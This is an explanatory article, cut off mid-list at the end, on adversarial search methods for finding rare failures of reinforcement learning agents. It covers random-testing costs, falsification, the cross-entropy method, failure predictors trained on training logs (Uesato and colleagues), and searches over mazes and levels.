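# Adversarial search over environment configurations to find failures of reinforcement learning agents

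## Rare failures and why random testing misses them

Adversarial search over environment configurations tests agents trained by reinforcement learning. The tester takes a trained agent, such as a program that parks a simulated car, and looks for starting situations from which it fails. Such an agent can succeed thousands of times in a row and still hit the same parked car whenever it starts from one particular place and angle. Random tests will probably never include that start. The search methods try to find such cases in far fewer runs than random testing would need.

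Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation of its environment and responds with an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, which training adjusts to increase the total reward over an episode, one run of the task from a starting situation until success, failure or a time limit. The agent is not told the right action, so it has to try new actions as well as those that have already worked. It therefore acts partly at random during training, and some training episodes fail for that reason alone.

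Developers usually vary the starting situation between training episodes because, as Biagiola and Tonella (2023) explain in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, a driving agent trained on only one track could memorise it. Variation pushes the agent towards a policy that works on tracks in general. But the agent may still handle some tracks much better than others, and a single success rate averages over all of them.

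### The Parking task

In Parking, a task in the HighwayEnv driving simulator, an agent controls a car's throttle and steering. It must stop the car in one of the car park's 20 spots, facing the right way. In Biagiola and Tonella's version, the agent receives a penalty at every step in proportion to its distance from the target, a fixed bonus on arrival and a large penalty for hitting a parked car. An episode ends when the car parks successfully, collides or reaches the time limit, and the last two outcomes count as failures.

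The environment configuration is everything the tester fixes before the episode starts. For Parking it has four parts. Here is one complete configuration, with the constraints that every valid configuration must satisfy:

| Setting | Example | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Target spot | 20 | a whole number from 1 to 20, with no parked car in that spot |
| Heading of the car | 0.0 | from 0.0 up to, but not including, 1.0, which would be a full turn |
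| Occupied spots | 3, 5, 6, 8, 13 | any spots from 1 to 20 except the target |
| Starting position (x, y) | (0.0, 0.0), the centre | x from −10 to 10, y from −5 to 5 |

Each configuration can be written as 24 numbers: one for the target, one for the heading, 20 ones and zeros for the spots, and two for the position. The target spot must be empty because a parked car there would make the task impossible, and the limit on y stops the agent's car from starting so close to its neighbours that no manoeuvre could free it. The developers intend these constraints to guarantee that some sequence of actions succeeds, but a tester still has to check that. Even this small car park has about 10.5 million possible layouts, before counting different headings and starting positions, because the constraints allow 20 targets and 2¹⁹ patterns of parked cars for each.

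Whether an episode ends in failure can depend on chance as well as on the configuration. The DeepMind paper *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) writes the configuration as x and groups all remaining chance events into a second variable, Z, which covers randomness in the simulator and in the agent's choice of actions. The tester picks x but neither picks nor observes Z. The failure indicator c(x, Z) equals 1 if the episode ends in failure and 0 otherwise. Each configuration therefore has its own probability of failure, and the agent's overall failure rate p is the average of those probabilities over P_X, the distribution from which configurations normally come.

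When runs of the same configuration can differ, one failed run may be bad luck. Biagiola and Tonella therefore ran each configuration ten times in their two non-deterministic simulators and counted it as a failure only if the agent failed in more than half of the runs. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) instead ran every test with the same random seed, so that a configuration always gives the same result. This takes less computation, but a failure found this way could depend on that one seed.

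### What random testing costs

Random testing draws configurations from P_X, runs the agent on each and counts the failures. It requires no assumptions about where the agent is weak, and the fraction of failed runs is an unbiased estimate of p. However, it needs many runs to find rare failures.

If each episode fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np) for small p. That chance is still about 37% after 1/p episodes and falls to 5% after about 3/p. To be confident that the failure rate is below some small ε, a tester therefore needs on the order of 1/ε episodes without a failure, or about 3/ε for 95% confidence.

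One of the agents that Uesato and colleagues tested, a simulated humanoid that had learned to stay on its feet, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 1,000 random episodes would catch a fall less than 1% of the time. After 300,000 episodes, more than the agent's whole training had used, the chance of having seen no fall would still be about 6.5%. A 95% chance of seeing at least one takes about 330,000. (An appendix to the paper puts the chance of seeing nothing after 2/p runs above one half. By the formula it is 13.5%.)

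The expected wait for that first fall was 77 hours, or about two and a half seconds an episode. Many simulators are slower. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes single runs that last tens of seconds, and at 30 seconds each, 330,000 runs would occupy one machine for nearly four months. That many runs would be impractical on a physical robot or in a car with a safety driver. Uesato and colleagues imagine a company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving, so its car is worth deploying only if it crashes less than once in that distance. By the rule above, the company would need about 300 million miles without a crash to be 95% sure of that. Retraining the car would produce a new policy, and the old miles would not be direct evidence of how often it crashes.

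A single failure also gives little information about how often failures happen. Uesato and colleagues needed about 510,000 random episodes to estimate a Humanoid agent's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

Lin and colleagues measured how long random testing takes to find a failure on four standard tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart, landing a spacecraft on a pad, driving an underpowered car out of a valley, and making a humanoid walk. They first ran each agent on 100,000 random configurations to count its failures. Then they ran random testing 20 times from scratch, each time counting the agent runs needed to reach the first failure.

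| Task | Failures in 100,000 runs | Wait predicted by 1/p | Average wait measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 226 | 442 | 492 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 610 | 533 |
| Mountain Car | 56 | 1,786 | 2,177 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 893 | 1,261 |

With only 20 repetitions, chance alone would produce gaps of roughly this size between prediction and measurement. The failure rates can't be used to estimate typical rates, because Lin and colleagues kept retraining until they had agents that failed at least once but fewer than 500 times.

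Parking is a milder case. Biagiola and Tonella trained their agent until it had succeeded in 100 consecutive episodes, yet random testing of the finished agent still found about one failing configuration in every 100. These results are compatible, because an agent with a 1% failure rate has a 37% chance of a perfect score over any given 100 episodes. When Xu and colleagues reran 4,547 logged configurations with a finished Parking agent, 1.4% failed. At that rate, 50 random runs would contain no failures about half the time, and finding 20 failures would take about 1,400 runs. Their own random tests found an average of 0.5 novel failures per 50 runs, where "novel" excludes failing configurations already logged during training.

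### Why there is no list of edges to test

Testers of ordinary software have a more efficient method than random sampling. In *Understanding on the Edge*, Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026) explain that boundary value testing is based on the idea that programs tend to break where their behaviour changes. The tester divides the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, then tests at the edges of the groups. For a function that accepts dates, the tester would try 31 and 32 January, and 29 February in both a leap year and an ordinary one. Many bugs occur at these edges because a programmer wrote "less than" instead of "less than or equal to".

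*DSpec2Test* (2026) derives such tests automatically from a written specification. It sets one variable at a time to its smallest or largest allowed value and leaves the others free. For a function that looks up position x in a list, it tries the first position, the last position and a list with only one item. A few such tests can expose an error that random inputs might take a long time to hit.

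The method works because somebody wrote down the conditions at which the program's behaviour should change, which nobody does for a learned policy. A tester can start the car at the limits of the Parking settings, x = −10 or x = 10, but those limits define which tests are valid, not where the policy starts to fail. At some heading within the allowed range, the agent may go from parking neatly to clipping the next car, but that angle depends on all the network's weights together and does not appear in any line of code.

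Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, make the same point about neural networks generally: their behaviour does not break down into logical conditions that an engineer could inspect. They instead search for the "frontier of behaviours", which they define as a set of pairs of similar inputs where the system handles one input correctly and the other incorrectly. They tested this approach on a car that had learned lane keeping by imitating human drivers. For a well-trained version of the car, the frontier lay almost entirely among unrealistic roads that break civil engineering guidelines. For a poorly trained version, it included many ordinary roads. The task was the same in both cases, so a tester could not have worked out where to look from a description of the task. Although the car was not trained by reinforcement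 learning, the finding carries over to agents that are.

In some tasks, the extremes of the configuration range are still a reasonable place to look for failures first. A pole that starts further off balance is harder to keep upright, and a lander that starts with a stronger push is harder to land. Lin and colleagues' method tests such extremes first, then spreads its tests evenly over the remaining space. On average, it found the first Cart Pole failure after 63 runs, compared with 492 for random testing, and the first Lunar Lander failure after 70 runs, compared with 533.

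The guess can be wrong, as in Mountain Car, where the hardest starts are in the middle of the range because a car standing still near the bottom of the valley has to build up all its speed. Lin and colleagues adjusted their method to begin in the middle, at position −0.5, but the failures clustered nearer −0.3. The adjusted method still beat random testing, needing 444 runs compared with 2,177. Across several agents, they found clusters of failures roughly where the difficulty of the task suggested, along with isolated failures elsewhere. They cite earlier work by Eniser and colleagues in which an agent could pass a harder version of a task and fail an easier one, so passing at the most difficult point does not guarantee passing at easier points nearby.

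Edges also multiply. A Humanoid configuration has 47 numbers, and setting each one to its minimum or maximum gives 2⁴⁷ combinations, about 140 trillion.

### Which changes count as a test

In a large separate literature, attackers make agents fail by altering what they observe, for example by adding small disturbances to a camera image until the network picks a bad action. Searching over configurations leaves the sensors alone. In Parking, a configuration search may start the car in an awkward corner facing the wrong way, but the agent still receives correct readings of its position. A sensor attack would leave the car where it was and give the agent a false position. Under Lin and colleagues' strict rule, the tester changes nothing after the agent's first action.

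Riccio and Tonella object to pixel-level changes because such changes can produce images no camera would record, so a failure on them may have no bearing on reliability. This objection is too strong if someone might interfere with the camera. But a failing configuration is better evidence of how an agent behaves when nobody is attacking it, because the situation could arise without an attacker if the simulator is faithful.

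How likely a configuration is to arise depends on the distribution P_X. A configuration is in-distribution if the process that generated the training situations could have produced it. Uesato and colleagues search only such configurations. Xu and colleagues also test outside the distribution, and for Parking they use target spots that were absent from training and starting positions beyond the usual range. A valid configuration can be out-of-distribution. For example, a configuration with target spot 7 can satisfy every constraint in the table above even if training never used that spot. If the agent fails there, it did not generalise to a new spot. A failure on an in-distribution configuration is more awkward for the developer, because the agent trained on situations from the same distribution.

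Biagiola and Tonella treat all their generated configurations as in-distribution because they satisfy the same validity constraints as the training ones. Meeting those constraints shows at most that a configuration could have come up in training, not how often it would. Because a search selects configurations that look dangerous, the share of its runs that end in failure does not estimate p. Their most productive search found failures in 27 of 100 Parking configurations, while random testing of the same agent found one failure in 100.

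### Hill climbing and genetic algorithms

Two general-purpose search procedures recur in this field. Both search for configurations with a high score, or fitness, which is meant to rise as the agent comes closer to failing.

Hill climbing starts from a single seed configuration. It makes several slightly altered copies, discards the invalid ones, scores the rest and moves to the best, then repeats until nothing improves or time runs out. In Parking, an alteration might shift the starting position by half a unit, turn the car or add a parked car. In an example from Biagiola and Tonella, the trained agent handles a configuration with a car parked in spot 19, right beside the target. Turning the agent's car from heading 0.0 to 0.5, so that it faces the opposite way, might be enough to make the agent fail. Because hill climbing only searches nearby configurations, it can stop at one that scores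 higher than all its neighbours and miss one that scores much higher in another part of the space, so testers usually restart it from many seeds.

A genetic algorithm maintains a population of configurations. In each round it picks high-scoring members as parents, combines parts of two parents to make new configurations (crossover), makes small random changes to some of them (mutation) and drops low scorers. For example, one parent could be the configuration in the table above, and the other could have target spot 15, heading 0.5, cars in spots 1, 3 and 9, and start (−1.0, 4.5). Swapping everything after the target spot gives one child with target spot 20 and the second parent's cars and start, and another with target spot 15 and the first parent's cars and central start. Both are valid. If the second parent's target had been spot 13, where the first parent has a parked car, the second child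 would have had a car in its target spot and the algorithm would have had to reject it.

Crossover lets the search explore a wider range of configurations than small changes do. A genetic algorithm can still fill its population with near-copies of one good configuration, so Riccio and Tonella also reward configurations for differing from those already found.

Hill climbing and genetic algorithms make little progress if the score only records pass or fail. For the agent that falls once in 110,000 episodes, practically every candidate scores zero and so do its neighbours, so hill climbing has no slope to follow and a genetic algorithm has no better parents to choose. Uesato and colleagues set aside the cross-entropy method, a classical technique for rare events that repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the worst cases seen so far, for the same reason. On that agent, it would have needed far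 more than 300,000 episodes to collect enough falls to learn from. A useful score has to rise before a failure appears. It should also take less computation than running the agent, because a search may score thousands of candidates before it settles on one.

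## 2018: predicting failures from earlier, weaker versions of the agent

Well before 2018, engineers testing aircraft and car controllers were already using scores that measured how close a controller came to failing. A humanoid that either falls or stays up provides no such score, so Uesato and colleagues learned to predict failures from earlier versions of the same agent, which fell far more often.

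### Scores that measure closeness to failure

Falsification is the search for an input that makes a system break a written requirement. *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues, 2011) uses a simulated automatic gearbox as an example. The tester sets the throttle opening at each moment of a 30-second drive, and the simulator returns the speeds of the car and the engine. The requirement is that the car always stays under 120 km/h or the engine always stays below 4,500 revolutions per minute. A throttle schedule breaks this requirement only if it pushes both speeds past their limits.

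Abbas and colleagues give each run a number, called its robustness, rather than just a pass or a fail. The number is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it didn't, and its size is the margin. If the only requirement were the 120 km/h speed limit, a drive that peaks at 110 km/h would score 10, one that peaks at 118 would score 2, and one that peaks at 123 would score −3. The first two drives both pass, but the second is a better place to continue searching because it came closer to failing.

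The search is a random walk through throttle schedules. It alters the current schedule, simulates the result and tends to move towards lower robustness, but sometimes accepts a higher value to avoid getting stuck. On complex models, it found violations more consistently than uniform random sampling.

The robustness score can mislead the search. Suppose a failure requires a car to exceed both 120 km/h and 4,500 revolutions per minute. A drive that peaks at 115 km/h and 4,000 revolutions per minute has margins of 5 and 500. Because both limits must be broken, the usual definition takes the larger margin, 500, as the score. Raising the peak speed to 119 km/h would leave the score at 500, even though the car came closer to failing. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, warn that variables with large numerical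 values can dominate robustness in this way. Rescaling the variables helps, but the tester has to know their ranges. For cars and aircraft, the survey describes a simpler score in common use, the miss distance, which is how close the vehicle came to a collision. Minimising robustness is still a common approach to falsification, according to *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026).

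One drawback is that these searches tend to converge on a single failure, often the most severe or the most likely, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out. Some methods deliberately look for the most likely failure, including adaptive stress testing, which came out of work on aircraft.

The cross-entropy method approaches rare events in stages. De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, demonstrate it on a small network whose five links have random lengths. They want the probability that the shortest route across the network is at least 2 units long, which happens about 1.3 times in 100,000. Each round has three steps:

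1. Draw 1,000 sets of link lengths from the current distribution.
2. Sort the sets by the length of their shortest route, and place a threshold so that only the longest tenth reach it.
3. Move the average link lengths towards those of the longest tenth, with weights that correct for any earlier moves away from the original distribution.

| Round | Threshold for the shortest route | Average length of link 1 | Average length of link 2 |
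|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0.250 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.575 | 0.513 | 0.718 |
| 2 | 1.032 | 0.873 | 1.057 |
| 3 | 1.502 | 1.221 | 1.419 |
| 4 | 1.917 | 1.681 | 1.803 |
| 5 | 2.000 | 1.692 | 1.901 |

The first round only needs some routes to be longer than others, even if none reaches length 2. The next round can then start from a distribution in which long routes are more common. After 5,000 draws, the method has a distribution that often produces the rare event. De Boer and colleagues then drew 100,000 samples from it and corrected for the change in distribution, estimating the probability with a relative error of about 3% in three seconds. Plain random sampling took 100 million draws and about 6,350 seconds to reach the same precision.

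*Falsification of temporal properties of hybrid systems using the cross-entropy method* (Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos, 2012) applied the cross-entropy method to control systems, adapting the distribution of test inputs. Multilevel splitting, which dates from 1951, also raises a threshold in stages, but it keeps a population of test cases instead of adjusting a distribution. At each stage, it discards the cases that miss the threshold, copies the survivors and randomly alters the copies. An event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 can then be split into five steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each, which ordinary sampling can measure.

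### Why a yes-or-no signal defeats them

Suppose De Boer and colleagues had scored each route 1 if it was at least 2 units long and 0 otherwise. The first 1,000 draws would have had only about a 1.3% chance of containing a 1. Even if one or two draws scored 1, the threshold for the top tenth would be 0. Every draw would meet it, so the third step would average all 1,000 and return roughly the distribution it started from. The threshold cannot rise to 1 until about a tenth of the draws are failures (routes scoring 1).

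A humanoid that falls once in 110,000 episodes is much further from that point. A random walk stalls for the same reason as hill climbing. Multilevel splitting reduces to random testing because its only threshold is the fall itself.

A tester could try to write a gradual score by hand, such as the lowest height of the humanoid's head or the car's closest approach to a wall. Such a score might work, but the tester would have to guess what the agent looks like when it is nearly failing. That guess could be wrong, since a fast driver may pass close to the wall on purpose and a humanoid may crouch to keep its balance. The tester would also need a full run of the agent for every configuration the search scores. Uesato and colleagues compared their method with random testing and with replaying old failures, but not with a search guided by a hand-written score.

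### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

The cross-entropy method makes a rare event common by temporarily relaxing the definition of failure. Uesato and colleagues kept the definition fixed and instead used failures from earlier, weaker versions of the agent. An agent that will eventually fall once in 110,000 episodes falls often early in training, and the training log already records those falls. If the configurations that were most dangerous for the early agent are also the most dangerous for the finished one, researchers can use the log to choose which configurations to test.

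What the tester would like to know is the probability that the agent fails from each configuration x:

f\*(x) = P(c(x, Z) = 1).

Here c is the failure indicator and Z stands for the chance events in a run. The failure predictor f, which Uesato and colleagues call an adversarial value function (AVF), is a neural network trained to approximate f\*. Its input is the configuration, not the observations the agent receives during the episode, so it can score a configuration before the agent takes a step.

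#### What the best search would do

If the tester knew f\* exactly, the fastest way to produce a failure would be to run the configuration with the highest value again and again. Call that highest value m. Until the first failure, a search sees nothing but successes, so it might as well fix its list of configurations x₁, x₂, … in advance. Chance events in separate runs are independent, so the probability that the first k runs all succeed is

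(1 − f\*(x₁)) × (1 − f\*(x₂)) × … × (1 − f\*(xₖ)).

No factor can be smaller than 1 − m, so no list can bring this probability below (1 − m)ᵏ. Repeating the most dangerous configuration reaches that limit for every k and finds a failure after 1/m runs on average. Random testing needs 1/p runs on average, where p is the failure rate over all configurations.

If an agent fails with probability 0.01 on 1% of configurations and never fails on the rest, its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Random testing would then need about 10,000 episodes to find a failure. A tester with a perfect predictor would pick one of the risky configurations and repeat it, which would take about 100 episodes. No choice of configuration can reduce that number, because even a risky configuration fails only at random. In a simulator with no randomness, each configuration either always fails or never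 does, so a tester with a perfect predictor would need only one episode.

#### What the practical search does

A learned predictor will make mistakes. If its top-ranked configuration happens to be one that the agent always handles, repeating it will never produce a failure. The practical algorithm therefore tries a different configuration each time:

1. Draw n configurations from the normal distribution P_X, without running the agent on any of them.
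2. Compute the prediction f for each.
3. Run the agent once, on the configuration with the highest prediction.
4. If the agent succeeds, start again with n new configurations.

Even a perfect predictor can only pick a risky configuration if the n candidates include one. In the example above, a set of 10 candidates includes one about 10% of the time, and the search needs about 1,050 episodes. With 100 candidates it needs about 160 episodes, and with 500 it needs 101, nearly as few as repeating the worst configuration. Each extra candidate takes one pass through a small network instead of a whole episode.

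The number of candidates also limits the gain. The search picks one of n randomly drawn configurations to run, so the chance that the agent fails is no greater than the chance that at least one of the n would cause a failure. That chance is at most np, where p is the probability of failure on a single random draw. A search with 100 candidates can therefore be at most 100 times faster than random testing, however good its predictor is.

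#### Learning the predictor from the training log

Uesato and colleagues trained f on the episodes that the agent had already played during its own training. The tester needs no new runs to get these episodes, and the early ones contain many failures. If the finished agent rarely fails, running it on many configurations would produce a data set with almost no failures.

The log contains results from agents of very different ability. Early in training, the agent may have fallen from an easy stance because it could barely stand, while later it may have succeeded from a difficult one. The predictor therefore takes the stage of training as a second input, which lets it distinguish a difficult configuration from a weak agent. To search for failures of the finished agent, the tester sets this input to the final stage.

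At that stage the predictor has seen few failures, if any, so its probabilities may be badly wrong. A simple case, in which the failure probability splits into two factors, shows why this need not matter:

f(x, stage) = g(x) × h(stage).

The first factor depends only on the configuration, and the second, h, depends only on how far training has gone. Suppose an early agent falls in 40% of episodes from stance A and 4% from stance B, and training then makes every fall 1,000 times rarer. The finished agent falls in 0.04% of episodes from A and 0.004% from B. A predictor trained mostly on early data might still put the risk from A at 5%, which is more than 100 times too high. But the search will still choose correctly if the predictor rates A as riskier than B. Because h is the same for every candidate in the pool, it cannot change which one ranks first.

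The search can work even if the real failure probability does not split exactly like this, as long as the predictor trained on earlier agents ranks the configurations most dangerous for the finished agent near the top. In their survey, Corso and colleagues call this a continuation approach and consider it well suited to systems with learned behaviour, because training also produces a series of related but weaker systems. A hand-written controller usually has no such series. Biagiola and Tonella later used the method as the baseline for their search tool, Indago.

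### Finding the first failure

Uesato and colleagues tested the search on two tasks, evaluating five agents separately on each. In Driving, the agent steers a car in the racing simulator TORCS. The configuration is the shape of the track, and any collision with a wall counts as a failure. In Humanoid, the agent controls a simulated body with 21 degrees of freedom. The configuration is the set of joint positions in the body's initial standing pose, and a fall counts as a failure. They used a different training algorithm for each task, so the results do not depend on a single algorithm.

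They compared the predictor with random testing and with a simpler use of the log, which they call prioritised replay. Replay needs no predictor. It runs the finished agent on the configurations that led to failures during training, starting with the most recent.

The table gives the number of episodes before the first failure. Each cell shows the lowest, median and highest figure across the five agents.

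| Task | Failure predictor | Replay | Random testing | Gain of predictor over random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 3 / 5 / 11 | none found | 200 / 1,000 / 2,700 | 65 / 198 / 250 times |
| Humanoid | 19 / 33 / 56 | 9,000 / 10,000 / 220,000 | 60,000 / 110,000 / 180,000 | 2,100 / 3,100 / 3,800 times |

The predictor's worst result was far better than random testing's best in both tasks. The search's gain over random testing cannot exceed the number of candidates it scores for each episode it runs, and the gain in Humanoid was so large that the search must have scored thousands per episode.

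The agents still survived most of the configurations that the predictor chose. A first failure after 33 episodes corresponds to a failure rate of about 3% per run, and one after 5 episodes to about 20%. The predictor may have included many harmless configurations among its top choices, or it may have found dangerous ones in which the agent falls only occasionally. The number of episodes before the first failure is not enough to distinguish these explanations. A developer would want to distinguish them before trying to fix the agent, and could do so by rerunning each chosen configuration many times.

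#### Why replaying old failures is not enough

In Driving, replay never found a failure for any of the five agents, although random testing found one for each of them. The agent had learned to handle every track on which it had crashed during training and could still crash on others. The same thing happened in one of the five Humanoid runs. (The 220,000 in the table may be the point at which that replay ran out of configurations, since the same paper reports that it never found a failure.)

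In Humanoid, replaying past falls took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, about a tenth of what random testing needed, so past falls do help predict where the finished agent will fall. But replay can only test configurations the agent has already met. The predictor can also score new ones, and in the median Humanoid case it needed about 300 times fewer episodes than replay.

The difference is clearest in Driving, where the predictor found failures within 3 to 11 episodes and replay found none, although both used the same log. The finished agents no longer failed on the tracks that replay retried, but they must still have had the underlying weakness, because they failed on other tracks similar enough for a network to recognise.

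#### How much time it saves

Counting only episodes exaggerates the gain, because the predictor has to be trained first. In Humanoid, training the predictor took 70 minutes and the guided search took 6 minutes, while random testing took 77 hours. The whole procedure was therefore 61 times faster than random testing, although the guided search needed about 3,100 times fewer episodes.

Some of the difference comes from the search itself, which took about 11 seconds per episode (33 episodes in 6 minutes), compared with about 2.5 seconds in random testing. Scoring the candidates probably accounts for much of the extra time. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, describe the method as finding in minutes what would otherwise have taken days. That is accurate for the search alone, but a tester who has to train a predictor first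 waits a little over an hour. The tester trains the predictor only once and can reuse it to look for further failures of that agent.

### Whether strong agents fail where weak ones did

All these gains depend on the finished agent failing in roughly the same situations as its earlier versions. If the final failures were unrelated to the earlier ones, the predictor's ranking would be no better than random, and the gain would be about 1. The smallest gain in the experiments was 65, so in each of the ten agents, at least one kind of failure must have persisted from earlier in training.

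This result covers only the easiest failure to find. Each search stopped at its first failure, which came from a configuration that the predictor already ranked highly. If an agent had one weakness left over from early training and another that appeared later, the search would stop after finding the old one.

Estimating the overall failure rate is a harder test, because the estimate has to account for all the failures. Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling, in which the tester runs risky configurations more often than they normally occur and gives each resulting failure a smaller weight to compensate. They proved that, with a perfect predictor, the most precise estimate comes from sampling each configuration in proportion to its normal probability times the square root of f\*. With their learned predictor, they adjusted the exponent instead of always using the square root. Coming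 within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence took 750 episodes in Driving, compared with 11,000 under random testing, and 15,000 in Humanoid, compared with 510,000. The weights keep the estimate correct on average as long as every failing configuration has some chance of selection. But if the predictor gives some of them a value near zero, most estimates will miss them and come out too low. Corso and colleagues note that Uesato and colleagues suggested combining the estimate with ordinary random testing to limit the damage from a bad predictor. Since Uesato and colleagues' estimates usually came within a factor of three, they cannot have missed much more than two-thirds of the total failure probability because of the predictor, but they could have missed a smaller share.

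The assumption has a physical basis in these two tasks. A stance that leans far to one side is hard for almost any controller to recover from, and a sharp bend is hard for almost any driver. If the danger lies mostly in the configuration, the order of difficulty will be much the same for a beginner and an expert, even though the expert fails far less often. The assumption is less likely to hold for an agent that changes its whole strategy during training, since the new strategy may fail in different configurations.

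More training did not always make the agents more reliable. In a separate experiment, Uesato and colleagues took 50 versions of a Humanoid agent from evenly spaced points in its training and tried to identify the most reliable one. Choosing by the predictor-based estimates gave, in the median case, a version that fell once in 100,000 episodes, while choosing by random tests gave one that fell once in 30,000. The last version from training, which most developers would have kept, fell once in 50,000 episodes, about twice as often as the version chosen with the predictor.

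This does not contradict the assumption. If the later training had made every fall twice as likely, the ranking of configurations would stay the same and the search would work as before. But the later training might have introduced a new kind of fall, and overall failure rates do not show which of these happened.

In the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, a reviewer thought it plausible that agents fail in related ways throughout training, and said this matched most of their own experience with neural networks. But they also gave an example where the assumption could be wrong. Suppose an agent learns how to start a car late in training. Before then, a situation with a car in it is harmless because the agent can't do anything with the car. Afterwards, the same situation may be one of the most dangerous. The agent can't fail in this way until it becomes more capable, so the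 failures of its weaker versions don't help predict this one.

The log would then contain many episodes in which a car was present and nothing went wrong, and a predictor trained on them would learn to rank such situations as safe. The stage of training is one of the predictor's inputs, so in principle it could learn that cars become dangerous later, but it would need examples. If the new failure could occur only in the last 50,000 training episodes, at a rate of one in 110,000, there would be only about a 37% chance that the log contained even one example.

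A search that always runs the top-ranked candidate would be very unlikely to find the mistake. Suppose it draws 3,000 candidates at a time and every situation with cars ranks below the top 1%. It would run one of those situations only if none of the 3,000 candidates came from the top 1%, and the chance of that is less than one in ten trillion. Random testing would run those situations as often as they normally occur, so it is far better than the guided search at finding this kind of failure. The guided search does badly here because of the same large pool that made it so fast in Humanoid.

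A tester can limit the loss by using random testing for half of the episodes. Familiar failures are still found quickly, though finding them may take up to about twice as many episodes as with guided testing alone. A failure that the predictor has learned to ignore takes about twice as many episodes to find as with random testing alone. If it occurs once in 110,000 episodes, finding it takes about 220,000 on average.

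## From 2018: searching over maps and scenes

The failure predictor can only choose among configurations drawn from the usual distribution. A search that alters configurations can, for example, start from an ordinary maze, change one wall at a time and arrive at a maze that the random generator would almost never produce.

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (2018), Ruderman, Everett and colleagues searched for mazes of this kind. Uesato and Kumar worked on both this project and the failure predictor. Ruderman presented the paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in May 2019.

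### Simple mazes that defeat good navigators

The agents in this study see a 3D maze from a first-person view and have to find a goal. A program generates the mazes, and reinforcement learning agents had recently reached human-level performance when averaged over them. Ruderman and colleagues suspected that the generator might have biases that the average would hide, so they optimised the maze's structure to make the agent do as badly as possible.

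The simplest such search is hill climbing over the walls of the maze. It makes altered copies of the maze, discards any in which the walls cut the agent off from the goal, runs the agent several times on each of the rest, and continues from the maze that the agent solved least often.

Repeated runs give this search a graded measure of failure, which the humanoid's falls could not provide. If an agent reaches the goal in 19 of 20 runs on one maze and in 16 of 20 on another, the second maze is the better one to continue from. This only works if some of the starting mazes cause failures often enough to show up in 20 runs. The search also takes a lot of computation, since 20 rounds of ten copies, with 20 runs per copy, would require 4,000 full runs of the agent in a 3D simulator.

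Ruderman and colleagues found mazes on which agents with high average scores failed catastrophically. Some of these mazes were surprisingly simple. Mazes found by searching against one agent also caused other agents to fail, including some with significantly different network architectures.

The transfer makes it unlikely that each failure came from an accident in one network's weights. The mazes could be hard for any agent, but they are simple, so the agents more likely share a weakness that came from similar training. If so, replacing the network and training again on the same generator may leave the weakness in place. A tester can check by running the new agent on the mazes already found, which takes a few episodes per maze rather than the thousands needed to find one.

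### What a failure on an unusual maze shows

A maze that is simple for a person can be almost absent from training. Suppose a generator divides the maze into 256 squares and gives each a 50% chance of being a wall. It could produce a maze with fewer than 20 wall squares, but would do so less than once in 10⁴⁸ mazes. An agent could therefore train for years on cluttered mazes without ever having to cross an open room.

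The main objection to searching by alteration is that many changes, each small and valid, may together produce a maze far from anything the agent trained on. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), a set of tests modelled on experiments with animals, includes an example of such a shift. An agent trained by reinforcement learning on many random 2×2 mazes performed considerably worse on 3×3 mazes. This result concerns generalisation to larger mazes and does not show whether the agent has any rare failures on 2×2 ones.

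If an agent fails on an altered maze that has a route to the goal, this refutes the claim that it has learned to solve mazes in general. But the failure may have almost no bearing on how often the agent fails on the generator's own mazes. In the coin-toss example, an agent could fail on every maze with fewer than 20 walls without measurably changing its overall failure rate.

Users care about the failure rate in deployment, where layouts don't come from the training generator. Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments*, give the example of a household robot that has to work in any customer's home as well as in the test homes. A nearly empty room may be extremely rare in the generator's output but common in houses. The objection is therefore strongest when training and deployment share a distribution, and much weaker when a programmer chose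 the training distribution for convenience.

### An archive of levels that provoke different behaviour

Hill climbing returns one maze per search, and several searches may produce nearly identical mazes. Bhatt and colleagues wanted a collection of levels that make an agent behave in different ways. Their method, DSAGE, is a form of quality diversity search, which stores its results in a grid called an archive. The tester chooses the grid's axes, and each cell holds only the best level found so far with that combination of values.

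For mazes, one axis was the number of wall squares, from 0 to 256. The other was the average length of the agent's path, from 0 to 648 steps, where 648 meant that the agent never reached the goal. A maze scored 1 if it was solvable and 0 if it wasn't. The search therefore tried to fill the grid with solvable mazes at every density of walls, from ones the agent finished quickly to ones it never finished. The failures were grouped along the 648-step edge of the grid.

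In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained the agent by reinforcement learning on mazes that a second algorithm kept adjusting to the limits of the agent's ability. Its aggregate solve rate on held-out test mazes was close to perfect, while the next best training method's rate was below 80%.

Because the outcome of an episode is partly random, Bhatt and colleagues ran the agent 50 times on every maze they evaluated. To reduce the number of evaluations, they trained a surrogate model and consulted it first:

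1. Run the agent on a batch of random mazes and train the surrogate on the results.
2. Search for new mazes using only the surrogate's predictions, and store them in a provisional archive.
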